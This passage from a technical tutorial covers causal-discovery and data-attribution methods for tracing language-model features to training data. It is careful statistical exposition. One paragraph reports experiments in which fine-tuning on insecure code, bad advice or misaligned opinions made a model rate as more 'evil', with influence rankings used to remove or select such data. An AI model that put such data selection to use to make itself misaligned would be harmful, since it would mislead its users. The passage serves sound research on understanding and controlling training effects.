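The first section described two features that are strongest at a middling amount of code and do not affect each other. In numbers, they might be

F1 = −D1² + e1

F2 = −D1² + e2

where D1, e1 and e2 are again independent normal variables with variance 1. D1² has variance 2, so each feature has variance 3 and their covariance is 2, which gives a correlation of 2/3. D1 itself is uncorrelated with both features, so the partial correlation is also 0.67, although the features are independent given D1. The same holds for any X = Z² + noise and Y = Z² + noise with these variances. About 22 runs would be enough for Fisher's test to find this false link 80% of the time.

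In the same three columns, partial correlation also misses real links. Code strongly affects both features, but its correlation with each is zero, and so is its partial correlation with each given the other. With exact correlations, PC would delete both of these links and keep the one between the features. It would get all three pairs wrong, because the true graph has arrows from code to both features and no link between them.

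PC misses the links between code and the features because the peak is exactly at the average amount of code. If the peak is half a standard deviation above the average, code correlates with each feature at 0.5 and PC can find both links. But the partial correlation between the features given code is still 0.67, so the false link between them remains.

### When non-normal data do no harm

Giudice and colleagues distinguish two ways the PC algorithm relies on normality. The algorithm treats zero partial correlation as conditional independence, and it uses the normal distribution to calculate the cut-off for each test.

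PC treats zero partial correlation as independence, which depends more on the relations being linear than on the variables being normal. In a linear model with independent noise terms, the correlations depend only on the coefficients and the noise variances. If we replace e1 and e2 in the running example with coin tosses worth +1 or −1, every correlation in the table of PC's tests stays the same, so PC would return the same graph if it had the exact correlations.

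With a large sample, the cut-off usually works even when the data are not normal. By the central limit theorem, a sample correlation is approximately normal in large samples as long as the variables have finite fourth moments. Giudice and colleagues add that if the true correlation is zero, its estimate varies as much as it would with normal data. This is true when the two sets of prediction errors are independent, but not when they are merely uncorrelated.

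An example from Shah and Peters (2019), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, shows the difference. In the terms used here, code doesn't change the average of either feature but does change how much each varies between seeds:

F1 = D1 · e1

F2 = D1 · e2

The features are independent given D1, and their partial correlation is zero. But when D1 is far from its average, both features tend to be far from their averages too, so the standard deviation of the estimated partial correlation is √3 times what Fisher's formula assumes. At a significance level of 0.01, the test would falsely find a link in about 14% of experiments, and more runs would not reduce that rate.

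### Rank correlations

Measuring a feature on the wrong scale can make a linear relation nonlinear. In the earlier chain, F1 correlates with D1 at 0.8 and with F2 at 0.5. Suppose F1 is the logarithm of the odds that the bracket probe is right, and is normally distributed with variance 1. If the researcher records the odds themselves, F1's two correlations shrink to 0.61 and 0.38, and the partial correlation of D1 and F2 given F1 rises from 0 to 0.23. With about 220 runs, she would probably report a direct effect of D1 on F2 that doesn't exist.

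Ranking the runs by odds gives the same order as ranking them by log-odds, so a method that uses only ranks avoids this error. Harris and Drton (2012), in *PC Algorithm for Gaussian Copula Graphical Models*, build such a version of PC. They assume the Gaussian copula model mentioned earlier: each recorded variable is a strictly increasing function of a hidden one, and the hidden variables are jointly normal. The algorithm has three steps:

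1. For each pair of variables, calculate Spearman's correlation ρ_S, which is the ordinary correlation between their ranks.
2. Convert it into an estimate of the correlation between the hidden variables, ρ = 2 sin(πρ_S/6).
3. Run PC with partial correlations calculated from these estimates, deleting a link when the absolute value is at most some threshold γ.

Harris and Drton prove that for a suitable threshold, the probability of a wrong graph is at most

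$$\frac{A}{2}\,p^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{B\,\lambda^4\, n\, c^2}{36\,q^2}\right)$$

Here *p* is the number of variables, *c* is the smallest non-zero partial correlation, and *q* is the largest number of neighbours plus two. λ measures how far the variables are from determining one another, and A and B are constants. The result still requires faithfulness. If no variable has more than a fixed number of neighbours, the consistency guarantee is as strong as the one for normal data. In simulations, the rank version did as well as ordinary PC on normal data and considerably better on non-normal data that fitted the copula model.

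Using ranks doesn't help when features peak at an intermediate amount of code, because no increasing function can make a hump-shaped relationship linear. The rank correlation between code and each feature is also zero, so the rank version returns the same wrong graph.

The copula model allows any continuous distribution for a single variable, so a feature with two peaks doesn't violate it on that account alone, but tied values do. Harris and Drton rely on continuous variables having no ties, whereas an autoencoder unit that is zero on 99% of inputs has almost all its values tied. Software typically gives tied values their average rank. Suppose two units each switch on when a hidden normal variable passes a threshold, which happens for one input in 128. If the hidden variables correlate at 0.5, the rank correlation is only about 0.11, and the formula converts it to 0.12 instead of 0.5. Correlations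 this shrunken no longer cancel as they should in the partial correlation, so false links can appear, as they did when F1 was measured with noise.

Data groups that are either included or excluded also have ties. Statisticians can estimate a hidden correlation from how often two variables are "on" together, but this solves only part of the problem. Two units may be independent given the hidden variable behind a third unit but still dependent given only whether that unit is on, because knowing that it is off doesn't determine the hidden variable's value.

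### Kernel tests

A more general approach starts from an exact characterisation of conditional independence, which Shah and Peters take from earlier work. X and Y are independent given Z if and only if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X,Z)\,g(Y,Z)\big] = 0$$

for all functions *f* and *g* that have finite variance and average zero given Z. If the relations with Z are linear, partial correlation checks one such pair of functions, the errors of the two straight-line predictions. Kernel tests check a very large family of them at once.

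They do this by comparing similarities. For two runs with feature strengths *x* and *x′*, a common measure of similarity is

$$k(x, x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

which is 1 if the strengths are equal and close to 0 if they differ by much more than *s*. The researcher fills one table with the similarities between all pairs of runs in X and another with their similarities in Y. She centres both tables, multiplies them entry by entry and averages the result. If runs that are similar in X also tend to be similar in Y, the average is above what chance would produce, whatever the shape of the relation. This would reveal the effect of code on a hump-shaped feature, since runs with similar amounts of code have similar feature strengths.

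Testing for dependence with Z held fixed is harder. One method groups runs with similar values of Z and shuffles X and Y within each group to see how much dependence arises by chance. With five groups in the hump example, the amount of code still varies within each group, so F1 and F2 rise and fall together and the test may report a link. Narrower groups reduce this problem but leave few runs to shuffle. The kernel conditional independence test instead uses a flexible regression to remove the part of the similarities that Z can predict, then tests what is left. Its rate of false links is guaranteed only pointwise, so no fixed number of runs is enough for every distribution.

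The researcher also has to choose the width *s*, and the tests lose power as she holds more variables fixed. Computing time isn't a concern with a few hundred runs, but it can be with one row per input, because a table of similarities between 100,000 inputs has ten billion entries and takes up 80 gigabytes.

### Why every test needs an assumption

No cleverer test can avoid these trade-offs altogether. Shah and Peters consider all continuous distributions of X, Y and Z, and prove the following for any number of runs *n* and any significance level α. If a test satisfies

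$$P(\text{reject}) \le \alpha \quad \text{whenever } X \text{ and } Y \text{ are independent given } Z$$

then it also satisfies

$$P(\text{reject}) \le \alpha \quad \text{whenever they are dependent given } Z$$

Such a test has no power against any alternative. It does no better than ignoring the data and rejecting independence at random with probability α. This holds even if all the variables are bounded.

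To see why, we can start with any distribution in which X and Y are dependent given Z, and replace the digits of Z from the tenth decimal place onwards with digits that encode X. Knowing Z exactly now means knowing X almost exactly, so Y adds essentially nothing, and we can make X and Y exactly independent given Z. Every number in the table is still almost the same as before, so a test that seldom rejects independence in the altered case must also seldom reject it in the original one.

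Testing independence with nothing held fixed doesn't have this problem. The researcher can shuffle the F1 column across runs many times and see how strong its association with F2 gets by chance. Shuffling gives the right false-positive rate for every distribution, and the test still has power.

The theorem applies only when Z is continuous, though X and Y may take only a few values. If Z only records whether a run included code, the researcher can test the runs with code and the runs without it separately, then combine the results. This becomes impractical when she holds many groups of data fixed. Ten groups, each included or left out, give 1,024 combinations, so most combinations would have at most one run, and she would have to assume something about how the groups' effects combine.

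A feature's strength is very unlikely to depend on the tenth decimal place of the amount of code, so the theorem is no reason to give up on testing. It does mean she has to assume the relations are reasonably smooth, and it is best to choose a test that makes this assumption easy to judge.

### The generalised covariance measure

Shah and Peters designed their own test for this purpose. It keeps the idea of partial correlation but replaces the straight lines with any regression method. The researcher predicts X from Z with a fitted function *f̂* and Y from Z with *ĝ*, and for each run *i* multiplies the two errors:

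$$R_i = \big(x_i - \hat f(z_i)\big)\big(y_i - \hat g(z_i)\big)$$

The test statistic, the generalised covariance measure, is the average of these products divided by its estimated standard error:

$$T = \frac{\sqrt{n}\;\bar R}{\text{sd}(R)}$$

If X and Y are independent given Z, T is approximately standard normal in large samples, so at α = 0.01 she rejects conditional independence when |T| exceeds 2.576.

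In the hump example, a curved regression of each feature on code removes the part they share, and the false link disappears. The test also has the right error rate when code changes only how much the features vary, because sd(R) measures the actual variation of the products. Fisher's test found a link 14% of the time in that case. Shah and Peters use the same case to criticise an older proposal to test whether the two sets of errors are fully independent. The errors are uncorrelated but not independent, so such a test would wrongly report a link between the features.

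The test depends mainly on how well the regressions estimate the true averages of X and Y given Z. The product of their mean squared errors must shrink faster than 1/*n*. This holds if each error shrinks faster than 1/√*n*, which many flexible methods can achieve for smooth relations. With 400 runs, this suggests that each mean squared error should be well below 0.05 when the variables have variances of about 1.

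A regression that is only roughly right can still cause a false link. Suppose each regression in the hump example misses the same 10% of the curve's variance. Both features are then left with a shared error of variance 0.2, plus noise of variance 1, so the two sets of errors correlate at 0.17. With about 420 runs, she would report a false link 80% of the time. The product of the two mean squared errors is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, far above 1/420. She can check for this problem by comparing several regression methods on held-out runs, which is more familiar than judging the assumptions of a kernel test.

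The measure detects a dependence only when the conditional covariance, averaged over Z, is not zero. It would miss the earlier feature that appears when either code or legal text is present but not both. That feature's covariance with code is positive in runs without legal text and equally negative in runs with it, so the two cancel. When nothing is held fixed, the test becomes a test for ordinary correlation, so it also misses the effect of code on a feature that rises and then falls as the amount of code grows. Shah and Peters extend their test to variables with several components, so she could enter code as the pair D1 and D1², and the second component would reveal the rise and fall.

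### When the design makes a test exact

Shah and Peters mention an exception to their theorem: conditional independence is testable if we know the distribution of X given Z. The researcher usually doesn't, but she drew the amounts of data herself. To test whether code (D1) and F1 are dependent given legal text (D2), she can use a conditional randomisation test:

1. Choose a statistic for how much D1 helps to predict F1 once D2 is known, such as the fall in a flexible model's prediction error when she adds D1. Calculate it on the real table.
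2. Draw a new D1 column by the same random procedure that she used to design the experiment, given each run's D2. Leave D2 and F1 as they are, and recalculate the statistic.
3. Repeat this 999 times. The p-value is one plus the number of redraws that score at least as high as the real column, divided by 1,000.

She doesn't need to train more models. If D1 and F1 are independent given D2, the real column is one more draw from the same distribution, so the p-value is at most 0.01 in no more than 1% of experiments. This holds for any number of runs, whether the feature has heavy tails, has two peaks or is mostly zero. A poor statistic makes the test less powerful, but the test remains valid. She can use the largest of several statistics if she calculates the same maximum on every redraw.

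The redraws have to match the design of the experiment. If she trained 20 mixtures with five seeds each, she must redraw 20 amounts of code and use the same amount for all five runs on a mixture. Redrawing 100 separate amounts would treat the five seeds as independent evidence about the mixture. The guarantee also fails if she discarded runs because of their results.

The test works when she conditions on other data groups, but not when she conditions on a feature. The distribution of D1 among runs with the same F1 depends on how training turned code into F1, which is part of what she is trying to find out. If she estimates that distribution from the table, she again needs smoothness assumptions.

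PC ran eleven tests in the running example. Six held nothing fixed, and she can make these exact by redrawing or shuffling a column. Two checked whether F1 and F2 are linked given a data group. These are easy if the group is either included or left out, but need a regression if its amount varies continuously. The other three held a feature fixed, including the test of D1 and F2 given F1, which she needs to decide whether code affects the tracking of defined terms directly. Randomising the training data cannot make that test exact. She could run it as a generalised covariance test with two or three different regression methods, and leave the link undecided if the results disagree.

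## Estimating influence on features without searching for a graph

The PC algorithm has to infer how code and legal text relate to the features, even though the researcher set the amounts of both. If she only wants to know how much each data group changes each feature, she can estimate this directly, without a graph or the faithfulness assumption.

### Regression on random subsets

Suppose she has many data groups and includes each one in a training run with probability *q*, independently of the others. She trains a model on each random subset, measures the feature strength F, and fits

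$$\hat F = w_0 + \sum_j w_j x_j$$

where *xⱼ* is 1 if the run included group *j* and 0 if it didn't. Ilyas, Park and colleagues introduced this approach in 2022 to predict a model's outputs from its training data, and called the fitted predictors datamodels. Older methods, such as removing one example at a time, need new runs for each example. Kowal and colleagues note that these have become too expensive even for small models. With random subsets, the same runs serve every group and every feature.

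Because she drew the groups independently, each coefficient converges to

$$w_j = \mathbb{E}[F \mid j \text{ in}] - \mathbb{E}[F \mid j \text{ out}]$$

The regression coefficient for group *j* estimates the effect of adding that group, averaged over random choices of the other groups. This holds even if the true relation isn't linear, the feature's distribution has two peaks, or an unrecorded learning rate affects several features at once. The regression can still miss effects that occur only when two groups are both present, unless it includes a product term for the pair.

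The standard error of each coefficient is about *s*/√(*nq*(1 − *q*)), where *s* is the standard deviation of the regression's residuals. At *q* = 0.5, detecting an effect of *s*/2 with 80% power at a significance level of 0.01 takes about 190 runs. Each additional group reduces precision only about as much as losing one run.

The method is the same in the running example, where the amounts vary continuously. Regressing F2 on code (D1) and legal text (D2) gives coefficients of 0.3 and 0.4, which are their total effects. Detecting the effect of code takes about 170 runs. With 100 runs she would miss it nearly half the time, but this wouldn't change her estimate for legal text. In PC, by contrast, one missed dependence can reverse an arrow elsewhere in the graph. She can also report a 95% confidence interval of about 0.22 either side of the estimate.

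If she treats every document as its own group, she has more columns than runs, and ordinary regression has no unique solution. She can then use the Lasso, which chooses the coefficients that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \Big(y_k - \sum_j M_{kj} w_j\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

where *yₖ* is the result of run *k* and *Mₖⱼ* records whether that run included document *j*. The penalty sets most coefficients to zero, so the method assumes that few documents matter.

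To check the predictions, a researcher trains models on new random subsets and compares the predicted feature strengths with the actual ones. The usual measure is the linear datamodeling score, the rank correlation between the two across subsets. Even a perfect predictor scores below 1, because the actual strengths depend partly on the random seed used in training.

### Selecting the direct causes of one feature

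If she wants the direct causes of a single feature, she can use a reduced version of PC called PC-simple. Bühlmann, Kalisch and Maathuis (2009), in *Variable selection in high-dimensional linear models*, designed it to find the non-zero coefficients in

$$Y = \delta + \sum_j \beta_j X_j + \varepsilon$$

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Keep every *Xⱼ* that correlates with Y.
2. Drop *Xⱼ* if its partial correlation with Y is zero when any one of the other remaining variables is held fixed.
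3. Do the same with sets of two, then three, and so on, until too few variables remain to make up a set.

Unlike PC, it tests only pairs that include Y, and it adds no arrowheads. Its main assumption is partial faithfulness: for every *j*,

$$\rho(Y, X_j \mid X_S) = 0 \text{ for some set } S \;\Rightarrow\; \beta_j = 0$$

Bühlmann and colleagues prove that this holds with probability 1 if no *X* is an exact linear combination of the others and the non-zero coefficients come from a continuous distribution. As with ordinary faithfulness, this rules out exact cancellations but not near ones.

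Partial faithfulness is typically weaker than faithfulness. Suppose code strengthens two features equally, and one feature raises a test score by as much as the other lowers it. Code and the score are then uncorrelated. This violates faithfulness and could lead PC to draw wrong arrowheads. But code has no direct effect on the score, so partial faithfulness holds, and PC-simple correctly selects the two features.

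For F2 in the running example, PC-simple should select F1 and D2 from the other three columns. With 100 runs, it would do so in roughly three-quarters of repetitions, while PC recovers the whole graph in only a third. PC often goes wrong by deleting the link between code and F2 too early, but this is harmless for PC-simple.

PC-simple can tolerate such mistakes because it solves a narrower problem. The researcher must already know that F2 affects none of the other columns. If F2 affected F1, PC-simple would still select F1.

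Hidden common causes are also a problem. Suppose code affects F1, and an unrecorded learning rate affects both F1 and F2. Code is then uncorrelated with F2 but dependent on it given F1. Bühlmann and colleagues show that the same independences arise when code affects F2 directly but an indirect effect through F1 cancels the direct one. PC-simple drops code in both cases, which is wrong when the effects cancel. A regression of F2 on code and F1 keeps code in both cases, which is wrong when the learning rate is the hidden cause.

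If the only columns besides the feature are the amounts of each data group, and the researcher drew those amounts independently, partial faithfulness holds automatically in a linear model and searching has little benefit. Suppose 20 groups each raise a feature by 0.3 per standard deviation, and everything else that affects it has variance 1. With 200 runs, PC-simple would drop about half of the groups in its first step, because that step treats the other 19 groups as noise. A regression on all 20 would detect about 91% of them. PC-simple is more useful when the amounts are correlated and there are more groups than runs.

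The three methods make different assumptions about the same table of runs:

| Method | What it assumes about the table | Correct result for F2 |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on the data groups | She drew the amounts at random and independently | Total effects of 0.3 for code and 0.4 for legal text |
| PC-simple | Linear relations, partial faithfulness, F2 last in the causal order, no hidden common causes | Direct causes F1 and D2 |
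| PC with partial correlations | Jointly normal variables, faithfulness, no hidden common causes | F1 → F2 ← D2, with code acting through F1 |

### Imitating the retrained models

Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, avoid most of the training runs by imitating their results. They assign each training example to several random subsets. For each subset *k*, they fit a small "steering operator" that changes the output of one fixed model:

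$$\tilde o_k(x) = o(x) + B(h(x))\,a_k$$

Here *o(x)* is the model's scores for possible next tokens and *h(x)* its activations at one layer. The network *B*, which compresses these activations, is the same for every subset, while the matrix *aₖ* is specific to subset *k*. Training these parts has three aims:

- The adjusted model should predict the examples in its subset better.
- Its predictions on a random sample of other examples should stay close to the original ones.
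- The effects of different subsets should add up.

For a new text, the fall in loss under each operator replaces the result of a training run. The Lasso then estimates how much each training example contributed. The largest case had 11.4 million examples and only 1,000 subsets. Results from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a signal from few measurements, suggest that this can work if few examples matter. With *k* influential examples out of *n*, the number of subsets needed grows as *k* ln(*n*/*k*), which is about 617 for *k* = 50. This formula omits a constant factor, so it doesn't guarantee that 1,000 subsets are enough. The subsets also have to overlap in a suitable way, which Dagli and colleagues could check only indirectly at this scale.

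*STRIDE* tested its method on language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, using 256 training subsets for each size to obtain the true effects. The method's linear datamodeling score was between 0.158 and 0.179, compared with 0.141 to 0.159 for the best competitor on the three smaller models. On the largest model, the method took 9.9 hours, while the competitor would take an estimated 116. The method beat the same competitor on two of four fine-tuning datasets and lost on the other two.

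These correlations are low, although some of the disagreement may come from variation between training runs. The operators may also be a poor substitute for retraining. Dagli and colleagues describe them as fitted to the responses of retrained models, but the training objective uses no retrained models. An operator shows how a small add-on fitted to a subset would change the predictions, which may differ from the effect of having that subset in the training data from the start. Dagli and colleagues also train the effects to add up, which could hide real interactions between examples.

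In its present form, *STRIDE* can't measure effects on F1. Its operators change the model's output scores but not its activations, so a bracket probe would give the same result under every operator. The researcher would need operators that change the activations at or before the layer where she measures F1.

Min, Chen and Li (2026), in *GRASP*, drop the assumption that effects add up. To score a subset, they combine the sum of its examples' scores with a term that depends on

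$$\Big\|\sum_i w_i u_i\Big\|^2$$

where *uᵢ* is the direction in which example *i* pushes the model and *wᵢ* its weight. This quantity grows when examples push the same way, as near-duplicates do. On five benchmarks with a 50-million-parameter model, the average linear datamodeling score was 0.361, compared with 0.174 for TracIn. They also changed how they score single examples, so the gain isn't due only to the new term. Like *STRIDE*, the method predicts losses rather than feature strengths.

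### Influence functions

Influence functions, which estimate the effect of reweighting a training example, need only one trained model and can target a feature directly. Let θ̂ be the weights that minimise the average training loss. If we add ε times the loss on example *z*, the minimum moves to a point where the gradient of the new total is zero. A first-order approximation gives

$$\Delta\theta \approx -\varepsilon\, H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

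where *H*, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The effect on any differentiable measure *f* then follows from the chain rule:

$$I(z, f) = -\nabla_\theta f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

A positive value means that more weight on *z* would raise *f*. Removing one of *N* examples corresponds to ε = −1/*N*.

In the simplest case, a model with one parameter learns the average of 100 numbers by minimising half the squared error. *H* is 1, and the influence of a number on the parameter is its distance from the average. The formula predicts that removing a number that is 5 above the average will lower the parameter by 5/100 = 0.05. The true change is 5/99, or about 0.0505.

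The standard derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upward in every direction around it. Neither is generally true of deep networks. The Hessian is also far too large to calculate. For a model with 160 million parameters, it would have about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ entries. Researchers commonly approximate it with EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices, one describing how the layer's inputs vary and the other how the gradients at its outputs vary.

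Because training runs vary randomly, it is also unclear what the formula estimates. Mlodozeniec and colleagues study how the whole distribution of trained models depends on the dataset. They show that, in this framework, influence functions are a limit of unrolled differentiation, which tracks how a small change in an example's weight alters each training step. Their derivation doesn't require a convex loss, so it better justifies using the formula for deep networks. However, a calculation on one trained model may still differ from the average over seeds.

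If a researcher has a table of training runs, each with a fresh seed, the regression coefficients estimate how each data group shifts the average feature measurement. Regressing the squared errors on the data groups tests whether a group also changes the spread between runs. If the errors are normally distributed, about 200 runs are enough to detect a doubling of the variance by comparing runs with and without a group.

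### Tracing a component to its training data

Chen and colleagues (see the first section) replace *f* with a measure of how well one component performs its function. For an induction head, they feed the model repeated random sequences and measure how much the head raises the score of the token that followed the current token the last time it appeared. They also restrict the gradients and the Hessian to the head's weights.

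Computing influence over the whole training set would have taken too much compute, so they computed it only for every example in the part of training when the heads form. They then retrained the models through this period with the most influential examples removed or duplicated. Removing them delayed the heads, as described earlier, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Duplicating random examples had little effect. Many of the most influential examples were highly repetitive, such as XML files, LaTeX documents and strings of meaningless repeated text.

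The models with removed data and those with duplicated data eventually reached similar induction scores. The influential examples therefore mainly changed how early the heads formed, not whether they formed. A researcher who measures feature strength only at the end of training could wrongly conclude that such data didn't matter. She should also measure feature strength at an earlier step that is the same in every run.

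Influence in these experiments was also much less concentrated than *STRIDE* assumes. The top 10% of examples accounted for at most half of the total influence, and the heads still developed somewhat when the researchers blocked the training signal from a random 95% of examples in the period. If influence on features is similarly spread out, a method that looks for 50 important examples will miss most of it.

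Chen and colleagues then had a language model identify patterns in the 2,000 most influential examples for their smallest model and write programs to generate more text like them. Adding this text raised induction scores by 10% to 16% in models of four sizes. In the 160-million-parameter model, text based on patterns found with the smallest model raised the score by 9.8%, compared with 2.6% for text based on patterns found with the 160-million-parameter model. Small models may therefore be useful for finding data that affects larger ones. For autoencoder units, and for models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, the paper gives examples of influential text but does not confirm their influence by retraining.

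### Tracing a direction to its training data

*Concept Influence*, the method of Kowal and colleagues, uses the activation along a direction as the measure:

$$f(\theta) = v \cdot a(x; \theta)$$

The direction *v* can come from a probe or be an autoencoder feature, and *x* is a test text. With F1 as the target, however, a higher activation doesn't mean the model tracks brackets better, since the activation could rise equally inside and outside brackets. A better *f* would be the difference between the average activations inside and outside brackets.

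Kowal and colleagues derive faster versions by simplifying the formula in stages. They first replace the Hessian and the other large matrices with the identity, which leaves *v* · ∇L, where the gradient is now with respect to the activations. They then replace this gradient with the difference between the model's activations on the training answer and on its own answer to the same prompt. The fastest version omits the model's own answer, leaving *v* · *a(z)*, the resemblance score described in the first section. For 1,000 examples, the full method took 1,170 seconds, the version using the difference in activations took 142, and the resemblance score took 57.

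To test the rankings, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on four datasets. Half the examples in each were harmless, and the other half contained bad medical advice, insecure code, misaligned opinions or faulty maths. They ranked the examples by influence on an "evil" direction, retrained on selected parts of the data, and had another model rate the answers. Removing the most influential examples lowered the evil score in every dataset. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could make the model more evil than training on everything. With the insecure code data, it raised the score from about 1 to about 10 out of 100.

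*Concept Influence* gave the best results on all four datasets, ahead of ordinary influence functions. But on the public collection of assistant conversations mentioned earlier, the resemblance score did best, despite being the crudest approximation. These experiments confirm that the rankings help control behaviour after fine-tuning. The raters judged the model's answers, so the results don't show how much the activation along *v* changed. It is also unclear from these results whether the method would work for features that form during pretraining, when *v* may not yet have a stable meaning.

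### Tracing the link between features and a behaviour

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, ask how training examples change the way features predict a behaviour. They chose 75 autoencoder features of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and fitted a linear model that predicts refusal from them:

$$W = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y$$

Each row of X holds the features' activations on one prompt, and Y is the log-probability that the answer starts with "I can't". For each of 200 fine-tuning examples, one training step on that example gave an estimate of how W would change. The formula separates changes in the activations (ΔX) from changes in the tendency to refuse (ΔY). An example that taught the model to refuse to write a story about murdering a warthog also strengthened the link between refusal and a feature for requests about religious and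 ethnic groups.

The coefficients in W are hard to interpret as causes. The linear model predicted refusal with 64% to 70% accuracy. On a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, its accuracy was only 1.6 percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. The largest positive coefficient usually belonged to a feature actually associated with fewer refusals. Habibi and colleagues attribute this to the penalty λ, but correlations between the features could also produce it. For a researcher interested in feature strength, ΔX is more relevant than the change in W.

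Their retraining test is also the weakest of the three. After fine-tuning on all 200 examples, the model correctly decided whether to refuse or comply on 79.5% of 200 test prompts. Filtering the examples automatically with the method raised this to 80%, and having people review the flagged examples raised it to 84%. The larger gain is nine prompts, and the model had scored 85% before fine-tuning, although it refused fewer harmful requests then. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment used one seed and did not compare their method with removing random examples.

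### Finding a graph by intervention alone

Mazaheri and colleagues do recover a graph, by forcing variables to take chosen values. They call B a most immediate child of A if the arrow A → B is the only directed path from A to B. In that case, no other path can cancel A's effect on B. They assume intervention-immediacy faithfulness, which means that forcing A always changes the distribution of its most immediate children, including in the smaller graph left when other variables are held fixed.

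In the earlier cancellation example, where code (D) acts on F1 directly and through F2, the method would work as follows:

1. Force each variable in turn. Changing D changes F2 but not F1, and changing F2 changes F1.
2. Add an arrow wherever a directed path exists. Since D → F2 → F1 is a path, this adds D → F1.
3. Test each arrow with the other possible direct causes held fixed. With F2 fixed, changing D changes F1, so the arrow from D to F1 stays.

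In a linear model, the assumption fails only if an individual arrow is too weak, so cancellations don't matter. For ten arrows with coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the chance that at least one is within 0.01 of zero is about 10%. Uhler and colleagues found that about 90% of comparable graphs violated strong faithfulness at the same threshold.

If the researcher can change the data but can't force a feature to a chosen strength, she can complete only the method's first step, which identifies the features each data group affects overall, as regression already did. She also needs separate runs for every intervention. Ten variables require ten single interventions and up to 45 further tests. With 1,000 runs for each, matching the number of rows per intervention in the simulations, she would have to train up to 55,000 models.

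Large interventions reduce this number considerably. If leaving out all the code lowers a feature by 1.5 times its standard deviation between seeds, about a dozen runs with code and a dozen without are enough to detect the change. In the simulations, intervention lost its advantage when the changes were as small as the noise. The method also assumes that no hidden variable affects two of the measured ones.

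### How the methods compare

The run counts for the first three methods refer to the running example.

| Method | Main assumptions | Training runs | What it estimates | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | Faithfulness, a valid independence test, no hidden common causes | About 400 | Graph of direct effects | Weak or cancelling effects |
| Regression on random subsets | Random, independent draws of the data | About 170 for the effect of code on F2 | Average total effect of each data group | Paths between features, interactions |
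| PC-simple | Linear relations, partial faithfulness, target last in the causal order, no hidden common causes | About 100 for the causes of F2 | Direct causes of one feature | Cancelling direct effects |
| *STRIDE* | Few influential examples, additive effects, operators that imitate retraining | One, plus others to check the result | Influence of each example on a loss | Changes in internal features |
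| Influence functions aimed at a component or direction | Small changes in weight, accurate approximation of the Hessian | One per seed | Local effect of reweighting an example | Effects of large changes to the data |
| Symbolic attribution | One small training step, a linear model that predicts the behaviour | One | Change in how features predict a behaviour | Whatever the linear model leaves out |
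| Intervention alone | Ability to force every variable, no very weak arrows, no hidden common causes | A set for each intervention | Graph of direct effects | Weak arrows |

Regression on random subsets is the best way to predict how a feature will change when a researcher changes the training data, if she has enough compute for the training runs. For single examples or large models, influence functions are the practical alternative, preferably with some retraining to check the most important results.

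She could still use a graph to learn whether data act on one feature through another. Regression shows that code raises F2 by 0.3, but not that the whole effect passes through F1. Influence functions don't show this either. Chen and colleagues count only effects on a component's own weights, although data can also act on it through earlier components. They considered adding up influence along the whole path, but found that this would mix the direct and indirect effects.

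Regression can rule out some explanations. Code raises F1 by 0.6 and F2 by 0.3, a ratio of 0.5. If F1 is the only route to F2 and the relations are linear, any other data group that acts through F1 must show the same ratio, so a group that raises F1 by 0.4 should raise F2 by 0.2. A different ratio would show that at least one of the groups reaches F2 some other way. Matching ratios are weaker evidence, because both groups might strengthen an unmeasured third feature that raises F1 and F2 separately. To tell that case from a real effect of F1 on F2, the researcher has to test whether code and F2 are independent given F1, or find a way to change F1 itself during training.

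## Checking whether an attribution is correct

The PC algorithm returns a graph whether or not its assumptions hold. The fastest checks reuse the existing table of runs and take seconds. They can show that a graph is wrong but not that it is right, so the researcher also needs data groups whose effects she already knows and, ultimately, new training runs.

### Reordering the columns

The order of the columns can change PC's output on real samples, though it wouldn't if the independence tests were perfect. Each deleted link changes which variables the algorithm may hold fixed in later tests, so after one wrong deletion it may skip the test that would have removed a false link elsewhere.

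In *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning*, Colombo and Maathuis (2012) ran PC on a table of 5,361 genes measured in 63 yeast cultures, using 25 random column orders. PC drew roughly 5,000 links each time, but only about 1,500 appeared in every order, and about 2,000 appeared in half the orders or fewer. They then used the graphs to predict which gene deletions have large effects, and compared the predictions with 234 deletion experiments. In an earlier publication, predictions from the original column order had beaten random guessing (p < 0.001). Predictions from the new orders ranged from much better than the original's to no better than guessing.

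PC-stable removes the skeleton's dependence on column order by listing every variable's neighbours at the start of each round and using those lists until the round ends. On the yeast data, the resulting skeleton had 2,086 links, mostly the ones that had appeared under nearly every column order.

With 50 variables and 1,000 rows, column order mainly affected the arrowheads, and the same should be true of the running example. In about 43% of experiments with 100 runs, PC makes both F1 and F2 colliders, which is the conflict described earlier. If the program lets the later result overwrite the earlier one, column order decides which feature appears to cause the other. Colombo and Maathuis instead mark the conflict with a two-headed arrow, which doesn't mean there is a hidden common cause, as it would in FCI.

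They also combine PC-stable with the conservative rule described earlier, or with a majority rule that makes M a collider if fewer than half of the separating sets contain it. Neither rule depends on column order, but both can leave very few links with a direction. On the yeast data, only about 90 of the 2,086 links kept one, and the resulting graph predicted the effects of deletions poorly.

### Comparing the graph with its own tests

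A program that overwrites conflicts can return a tidy graph that contradicts its own test results. Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *How PC-based Methods Err*, measure this with a coherency score:

$$\text{coherency} = 1 - \frac{\text{tests whose result contradicts the graph}}{\text{tests performed}}$$

Suppose PC has found both colliders in the running example and keeps F2 → F1. The graph is then D1 → F1 ← F2 ← D2, which implies that legal text (D2) and F1 are dependent, but PC's own test found them independent. One of its ten tests contradicts the graph, so the score is 0.9.

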